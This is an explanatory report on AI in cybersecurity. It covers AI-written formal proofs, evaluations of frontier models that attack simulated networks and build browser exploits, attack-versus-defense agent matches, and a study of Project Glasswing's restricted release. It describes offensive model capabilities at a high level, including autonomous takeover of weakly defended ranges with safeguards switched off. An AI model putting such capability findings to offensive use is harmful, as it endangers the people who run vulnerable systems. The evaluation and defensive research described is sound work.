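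Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. It reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't drop just because other flaws became more common.

Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. According to Google, memory errors are concentrated in recent code because people gradually find and fix those in older code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers add 100 memory errors a year and that half of any batch is gone after two years. The total settles at about 340. If all new code is memory-safe from then on and no old code is rewritten, about 43 errors are left after six years.

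Attackers gain almost nothing from this. They can write their own programs in Rust, but that doesn't help them break into anyone else's. But switching to Rust takes years and doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as showing a patient's file to the wrong person.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal verification can cover old C code and other kinds of mistake. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof.

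Suppose the volunteers have repaired the image code. It now compares the width w that the file declares with the actual length r of a row of the picture, and stops if r is greater than w. The specification is that the code never writes outside the w positions it has set aside. The proof has two cases:

- If r > w, the code stops before it writes anything.
- If r ≤ w, the code writes to positions 1 to r, all of which lie within the w positions.

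This covers every file that anyone could ever make, whereas a fuzzer can only report that it hasn't found a bad one yet.

Real programs need much longer proofs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. It has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Hardly anyone else did this because each person could verify only about two lines of C per working day.

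Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because writing proofs is an unusually safe use of a language model. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so nobody has to read the proof.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the startup Theorem. The two companies started from the small test programs that connect open-source libraries to Google's fuzzers. Claude, Anthropic's AI, had to prove that each test program would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks.

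Claude also found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed, because it could not prove an unsafe program safe. It patched hundreds of them, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the same report.

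The comparison with seL4 is impressive even on cautious assumptions. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's article, and if all of them had worked on nothing else for four weeks, the 123 libraries would have taken a little over one person-year. But the seL4 team proved much more, namely that the system does what its specification requires. Anthropic and Theorem proved that certain programs don't crash, so a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing could still pass. The person-years also leave out the cost of running Claude.

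### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a program and its surroundings. Anthropic and Theorem modeled programs that do one thing at a time and have a fixed amount of memory, running on RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use. They also covered only the parts of each library that the tests reach.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* why x86 is harder. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setup and 316 in the version his team had to handle. Eight days after Anthropic's article, the team published a proof covering full runs of one ordinary x86 Linux program. The proof assumes a particular processor, among other conditions, and does not rule out a crash during startup.

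Verified software sometimes fails, usually in the parts the proof did not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) is about a program written and proved correct in the language Lean.

Testers found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs, but they did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the support code on which every Lean program depends. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code, and followed up with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

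The specification can also be wrong. If the volunteers forget to require that the X-ray program show the right patient's picture, no proof will reveal the omission. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the bugs in verified software support their claim.

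### What attackers get from a prover

A finished proof is of little use to an attacker, except to show which code isn't worth attacking. It can also preserve defenders' head start. A new search method can expose flaws that earlier fuzzing missed, but if a proof rules out memory errors in a program, no method will find any. Galois, another company that sells verification, makes this case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, which argues for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them.

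An unfinished proof, however, can help attackers as well as defenders, because the work of proving things about code also uncovers bugs. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents translated parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean and proved statements about them. With only 16% of CPython done, the work had produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash the program or corrupt its memory. An attacker could use the same method and keep the bugs secret, so it matters who finds them first. Only the defender, though, has a reason to go on and finish the proof.

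Adoption of verified code is slow for reasons that AI only partly removes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, high costs and the possibility that nobody adopts the code. Of these obstacles, Claude has reduced cost the most. Every proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the programming language, and one may not exist for an old language such as COBOL, which is still widespread. Users still have to install a verified library, as they would any patch.

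## Attacking and defending agents tested side by side

Machine-checked proofs mainly help defenders, but an AI agent can work for either side. An agent is a model that pursues a goal on its own by running commands and reading the results. It can try to break into a computer if it has the address, or try to protect it if it also has the administrator's password. People argued about whether AI is better suited to attack or defense before anyone had tested it. Tests now exist, but most of those on the newest models measure only attack.

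### Arguments for the attacker

An attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a hospital's network has 100 flaws and its technicians have a 98% chance of fixing each one. The chance that they fix all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one will probably remain.

AI changes how quickly attackers and defenders can work, according to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). It can easily reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, build exploits and write deceptive messages. Monitoring systems, checking alarms and installing patches are harder to speed up, because they involve many teams and machines and a careless change can do damage. The National Academies therefore expect AI to favor attackers in the near term.

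Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 unrelated targets has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a related argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated systems do well when the signal is that clear. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as thoroughly as an attack, and Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between the two outages. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

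Chismon was making a forecast. Martin notes that, as of September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### Arguments for the defender

Defenders own the code, so they can test it before release, when flaws can't yet endanger users. They can also see inside their own networks. The National Academies think this could favor defenders in the long run, because an AI system that continuously checks and repairs a network works better with more access to it, and outsiders have little.

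Once inside, an attacker usually has to take many steps, and the defender needs to notice only one. If an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%. With a 10% chance at each step, it falls to about 3%. But an alarm helps only if somebody responds before the attack is over.

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that attack depends on deception and defense on detection, and that AI models are good at recognizing patterns but poor at being original or cunning. He concludes that automation lets attackers do more without making them much better at it. His example is XBOW, an AI system that topped a public ranking of hackers in 2025 by reporting almost 1,000 flaws, many of them fairly basic. He expects large, well-funded organizations to gain the most from AI defenses, and small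 ones that can't afford them to suffer more attacks. Murphy and Stone have a similar fear about trailing-edge organizations.

Maschmeyer's forecast depends on both sides adopting AI, on organizations patching faster than they do now, and on AI models keeping their current weaknesses. His essay came out on April 8, 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so he was judging older models.

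Andrew Lohn's study for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collects arguments about whether AI favors attackers or defenders and finds no single answer. Lohn thinks defenders can gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the routine work that overwhelms defenders and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders could then use their ability to delay and obstruct intruders, for example by demanding a new login at every machine. Tests can at least measure how reliable an AI defender is.

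### Twenty-three matches of 15 minutes

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They used a game on the training platform Hack The Box in which two teams receive identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team protects its own machine while trying to break into the other's.

Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had the administrator's password for its own machine, and the attacker had only the address of the opponent's machine. Each match lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn 300 points for attack (100 for capturing a file as an ordinary user and 200 for capturing one that only an administrator can read) and 200 for keeping its own services available. The researchers ran 23 matches on 20 different machines, for a total of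 46 team results.

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender did both, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

When every patch counted, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. But the defenders' lead disappeared when only patches that kept the machine working counted.

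The defending agents did much of the damage themselves, often by changing settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login. Twelve matches were draws, most commonly because neither team captured anything or lost any availability. In 10 of the other 11, the teams had equal attack scores, and the team whose services stayed up more won. On one machine, neither team found a flaw, patched anything or got in, yet they finished with 0 and 40 availability points out of 200.

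The strictest measure is harsh on defenders, though, because it requires a patch. A machine that nobody broke into and that ran perfectly throughout the match still counts as a failure if its defender didn't repair anything. In the published match results, 18 of the 46 machines (39%) had no intruder and full availability. Some of them survived only because the attacker was incompetent, but the outcome was still good for their owners.

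Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' 28.3% and either of the stricter defensive rates, and describe this as near-parity. But 46 results are too few to support that claim. They are consistent with equal rates, but also with large differences. For the comparison with 23.9%, the 95% interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. For the comparison with 15.2%, it runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. If the true rates were 28% and 15%, researchers would need about 155 results for each role to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

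The sample is also smaller than it looks, because both teams in a match faced the same machine. In 18 of the 23 matches, either both attackers got in or neither did. The 2% figure therefore overstates the certainty of even the defenders' lead in patching.

Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the software that ran the agents, and they end the paper by urging defenders to adopt it. Hack The Box kept the score, but the researchers judged from the agents' logs which agents had broken in and which had patched something. They also sometimes had to redirect the agents. They can't easily repeat the contest, because Hack The Box closed the game in June 2025.

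Still, the design is right for comparing attack and defense, since both sides had the same model, the same flaws and the same time limit. But it left out the wait for a patch to be installed, because the defending agent was already logged in to the only machine that needed it.

### Simulated networks with no one on guard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests only the attacking side, but on much longer tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, also includes short exercises where a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of those rated expert level. No model could do any of the expert-level ones before April 2025.

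AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish another range, based on an industrial control system, where it got stuck in the office part of the network.

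Ten attempts is also a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, though that improvement could be luck. The same version also finished the industrial range three times, which no model had done before.

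These ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests left out the defender's main advantage, the chance to catch an attack at any of its 32 steps. So AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

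AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is harder because it has stronger security controls and AISI did not deliberately plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and again no security team was watching.

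The speed matters even though nobody was defending. An attack that starts at ten in the evening and takes just over five hours is finished before the day staff arrive, so an alarm would have to wake somebody up or trigger an automatic response. Chismon says defenders can't yet trust automatic responses.

A range test can show when an ability exists, which corresponds to the January date in the hospital example. By April 2026, for instance, a model could take over a weakly defended network by itself. The test can't show when attackers will get a comparable model, or whether defenders using the same model would have stopped the attack.

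Repeated tests can show how much a head start helps. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model six months newer than its rival can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Six months is the low end of the lag AISI measured for open-weight models in 2025. If defensive ability grows at a similar rate, defenders with the newer model would have a substantial advantage, but only for work they can finish in those six months.

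### From patch to exploit

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures a narrower ability. It uses 41 flaws that Chrome's developers have already patched in V8, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the old version of V8 and the patch, and has to build a working exploit, as the gang did in the hospital example.

A program grades each attempt on 16 abilities, which the research group Epoch AI describes as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the model only reaches the faulty code. Higher up it causes a crash, and at the top it can run any command. With occasional prompts to keep going or wrap up, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 and reached the top on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached the top on two.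 Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The flaws had been public for some time, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen solutions during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new version of the test, built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop may not be entirely due to memorized solutions. While working on them, Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to V8's maintainers.

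A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 patched flaws from the Linux kernel, V8 and projects that Google fuzzes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%) within two hours each, with some of the software's protections turned off. Opus 4.6, released earlier the same year, exploited 15. noze reports a score of 42.4% for Astra.

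Scores also rose on other tests. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra averaged 59% on long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

These results count against Maschmeyer's expectation that AI would become less useful as attackers move from finding flaws to the harder work of exploiting them. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had once discussed the plan this exploit used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique that the model could have copied. Maschmeyer's claim about deception is still untested, because none of these benchmarks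 has a defender for the model to deceive.

We can learn little from ExploitBench about who finds flaws first, because the model starts with a known flaw. The benchmark is more relevant to the period between a patch's release and its installation. When few people could turn a patch into an exploit, a hospital that took two months to install the patch was running a moderate risk. That risk grows as models that can write such exploits become easier to get. Cheng and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months.

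ExploitBench does not test whether the models can repair the same flaws, and Chismon's point about clear signals may explain why. A program can check whether an exploit ran a command, but checking a patch takes judgment, as the rejected Claude Code patches in the study of the DARPA contest showed. Because attack is easier to grade, there is more evidence about it, and defense could be improving as steeply as attack scores, or more steeply, without being measured.

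The Hack The Box matches and the DARPA contest did score patching, but they took place in 2025, before Mythos Preview and Astra. In a more practical trial, AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for unsafe settings, and found and fixed several real problems. The trial shows that the models can help a skilled team that owns the system, but it doesn't show how often the models miss problems.

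A matched test would not settle whether defensive or offensive uses arrive first. Even if a model were equally good at patching and attacking, and both sides got it on the same day, defenders would still need time to install their patches.

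## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a model first

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders that time through a restricted release called Project Glasswing. It did not think it could safely release Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, so it offered the model to selected organizations for defensive work only. The main partners, the date they got access and the flaws they later published are all public, so an outsider could measure some of the effects.

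### The release of April 7

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic didn't name, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

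In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Such tools can run a line repeatedly without ever supplying the values that make it fail. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine.

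The maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a description of the flaw. The fingerprint does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the text has not changed since April.

In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

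On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if access is scarce. A small hospital would not qualify, but it could still benefit if the makers of its software did.

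### A natural experiment

A partner's count of what it found with the model doesn't show what it would have found without it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to isolate the model's effect using public records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that didn't. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing at any stage.

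The method is called difference in differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner published 20 flaws a month before it got the model and 60 a month afterward, a threefold rise. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because everyone's AI tools were improving. If the Chinese firms' counts rose by half over the same months, the partner's count is assumed to have risen by half without the model too, so the estimated effect of access is the remaining factor of 3 / 1.5 = 2. This estimate is valid only if, without Glasswing, both groups' counts would have grown at the same proportional rate.

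To compare proportions, Mosk took the logarithm of each firm's monthly count plus one. (Many firms publish nothing in some months, and zero has no logarithm.) A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between counts. Over a window from October 2025 to September 2026, the estimated difference was 0.784, and

e^0.784 ≈ 2.2

so the partners published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have if their counts had grown like those of the Chinese firms. With only 13 firms in the treated group, the uncertainty is large. A cautious 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.4.

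| Flaws published by the partners | Coefficient | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 0.784 | 2.2 |
| High-impact flaws | 0.919 | 2.5 |
| Flaws that work over a network without an account | 0.747 | 2.1 |
| Memory errors | 0.642 | 1.9 |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 0.720 | 2.1 |
| All flaws, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | −0.034 | 1.0 |

The imaginary launch tests whether the partners' flaw counts had been rising faster than the Chinese firms' all along. If they had, it would have shown an effect too, and it didn't. The other rows are evidence that the flaws AI finds are not mostly trivial. High-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose the most. The increase also wasn't confined to memory errors, which AI is well suited to finding because a crash confirms them.

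The factor of 2.2 describes a typical partner, since JPMorganChase, which published nothing, counts as much as Microsoft. The partners' combined total rose fourfold, from an average of 29 published flaws a month per partner to 116, while the total for all the Chinese firms rose by 23%. That gives a ratio of about 3.2, close to the 3.1 that Mosk got from a method that gives large publishers more weight. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft from about 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's count barely changed.

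### Who found the extra flaws?

The most direct evidence that access mattered comes from the partners' own security teams. The average partner published about 4 internally found flaws a month before it got the model and 32 afterward. Over the same period, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Old reports would have raised that median, so the extra flaws don't look like a backlog released all at once.

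But internal finds account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 a month per partner to 54, which accounts for roughly another 40%. For the rest of the increase, the finders are unknown. Most of the additional outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Unless they worked for another partner, these newcomers didn't have Mythos Preview, so something else must explain their success, perhaps better public models. If they preferred searching Google's code to a Chinese router maker's, the comparison would wrongly count their finds as an effect of Glasswing.

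Timing causes a similar problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, two months before the launch, and Chinese firms couldn't use that model either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change in February, the factor for Mythos Preview fell from 2.2 to 1.6, and the factor for the February change was about the same size. The split between the two is uncertain because the partners were already trying out Mythos Preview in March.

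Established outside researchers seem to have responded by looking for flaws elsewhere. Large software makers' bug bounty programs pay outsiders for valid reports, but usually not for flaws the company has already found. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whose discoveries became public in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were as likely as before to report something in any given month.

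The 57% drop is small in absolute terms, at about one flaw per person every two years. Even researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code rarely found more than one flaw there in a year. Their figures had also been falling slowly during 2025, before the launch. The shift still helps companies without access, because experienced researchers started looking at their code instead.

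### Could the partners keep up with the repairs?

Finding twice as many flaws might have overwhelmed the people who write patches. To test this, Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outsiders' reports of flaws to software makers and records the date of each. The partners took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before they got access, they fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days.

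The groups that package Linux software for users didn't slow down either, still taking a median of one day to ship a fix for a partner's flaw.

These figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published. The estimate of 2.2 implies roughly 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic counted over 10,000 flaws found in about the first month. Most of what the partners found was therefore still unpublished, and there may have been a growing backlog that public records can't show. In open-source projects, for which Anthropic published figures, maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws by late May.

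Public records also don't show who installed the patches. In the hospital example, Mosk's data would include the April 10 patch but not its installation in June. Murphy and Stone's figures show that few British businesses require prompt updates, so the delay between release and installation could matter a lot. The study measures how software makers used their head start, but their customers may have gained much less.

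### Did the partners forestall attacks?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for the Chinese firms. This doesn't necessarily mean that the partners got to the flaws first and prevented two thirds of the attacks.

But a share also falls when the total grows. Mosk therefore counted exploited flaws as well, this time comparing the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, and found no significant change. Before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Adding up Mosk's figures for each firm shows how much the growing total matters:

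| All partners together | Before the launch | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published a month | 343 | 675 |
| Exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Mosk estimates that the share fell by 1.2 points over three months, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The larger total alone accounts for 0.9 points of that, and the remaining 0.3 is well within the margin of error. So the fall can be explained without assuming that the partners prevented any attacks.

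Mosk found no clear change in the number of the partners' zero-days, the flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication. That number should have fallen if the partners had forestalled attacks. Zero-days did fall as a share of the partners' flaws, by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones, but this could be dilution. Companies often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack, whereas a flaw found in a scan is usually one that nobody is using yet. Adding hundreds of scanned flaws a month lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers use as many as ever.

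These results don't rule out a benefit from Glasswing. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a benefit would take time to appear. The counts are also very small, at about four zero-days a month across all partners. Mosk's estimate of the change in the count is compatible with anything from a 73% fall to an 84% rise.

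The same data are better evidence on the opposite fear, that publishing twice as many patches would give attackers twice as many clues. Models were already good at turning patches into exploits, as ExploitBench showed. People published more exploit code for the partners' flaws, roughly in proportion to the number of flaws, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Yet recorded attacks within three months didn't rise detectably. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since the catalogs record when an attack was first reported, which can be long after it began.

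### Chinese firms as a yardstick

Chinese firms are an odd comparison for Microsoft and Google. Five of the 267 firms, led by the router maker Tenda, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws, and most of the rest publish almost nothing. Restricting the group to 27 well-known technology firms reduces the estimated increase from 120% to about 90%.

Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and it restricts what they can tell foreigners. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese counts would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese firms published more flaws after the launch than before, and the share that independent organizations published without needing the firms' cooperation hardly changed. However, one of those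 organizations, VulDB, issued far fewer CVE numbers for Chinese products from May to July, which would have exaggerated the effect of Glasswing in those months. Public data also exclude any flaws that never reached a public database.

The comparison with Chinese products is weakest for attacks. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first public evidence that attackers have exploited it is 175 days for Chinese products and zero for the partners' products. A one-month or three-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products, and the main comparison included only eight exploited flaws in them.

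Large American and European firms are a more natural comparison, but the estimated effect is smaller against them. The partners published about 1.4 times as many flaws as expected when compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and the result is only weakly significant. This comparison has to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have received the model in June. That partly explains the smaller effect, since much of the partners' increase came after May.

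Some of the 26 may have had the model even earlier, which would mean the comparison group was partly treated and make the effect look too small. Cloudflare is one of the 26, and Anthropic cited it in the May update as a successful partner that had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Yet Cloudflare published no CVEs in April or May. A company that fixes its own servers has little reason to publish anything, because no customers need to install a patch. Mosk's counts would miss this kind of defensive work, even though it has the shortest installation delay.

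### Schneier's complaint

On June 8 the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

Anthropic had already given its reason for withholding information. By custom, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. This is a good reason not to publish where the flaws are, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic published so few totals. It gave counts of finds or fixes for Cloudflare, Mozilla and its own scans of open-source code, but not for most partners. Mosk's study later supplied some of the missing evidence from records that Anthropic doesn't control, but outsiders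 still can't check the claim of 10,000 serious flaws.

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers, Chris Drake, pointed out that nobody could be sure of that either without the data. Tests of a related skill, exploiting flaws, are evidence against Schneier's claim. According to Mosk, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Mythos Preview 57.2 points on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model could be the best at exploiting flaws without being much better than others at finding them.

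### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, describes a test by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one).

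If cheap models that anyone can download find the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview gives defenders much less of a head start. But AISLE had already done the hard part of the search by choosing which function to show the models. It also explained what the function did and where its input came from. Even with this help, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder, and only one small model fully worked it out.

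A reader then tried one of the small models on FreeBSD's repaired code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test with six models, three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model caught all ten but also raised an alarm on two thirds of the sound functions, its user would get about 6,700 alarms, ten of them real. Ordinary code is probably less misleading than newly repaired code, so the actual rate of false alarms should be lower.

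Fort agrees that the models are not enough on their own. He argues that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses the code to examine and filters out false alarms, and that many cheap models searching everywhere can beat one expensive model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay that weighs the skeptics' arguments, criticized how much help the small models had received. Fort replied in the comments that those tests were toy experiments and that AISLE's full product was the fairer comparison. He reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the product found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

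This is a reasonable argument about finding flaws, but a criminal gang with enough skill could build such a system too, so some of the head start had probably gone before Glasswing began. The gap between Mythos Preview and the small models was wider in exploiting flaws. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos Preview had to fit over 1,000 bytes of instructions through an opening of about 300 bytes, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, although some suggested other approaches that nobody has tested.

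### Countries without access

Glasswing gave its partners an advantage over criminals, but it protected some countries' software better than others'. The launch partners are all American, and firms in China and Russia could not join. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control that a private company imposed.

Foreign users gain some protection too, because people all over the world run Windows and Chrome, and a patch protects them whatever their nationality. The outside researchers who moved away from the partners' code also reported more flaws in Chinese products, though this estimate is based on very few people. Chinese firms have capable models of their own. AISI judged that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier.

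The obvious argument against including Chinese companies is that the two-day reporting rule could give their government an early list of the flaws that an American model had found. But leaving their products unprotected also puts people in other countries at risk. The flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which the attackers join into botnets that can attack a hospital in any country.

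### Restricting requests instead of the model

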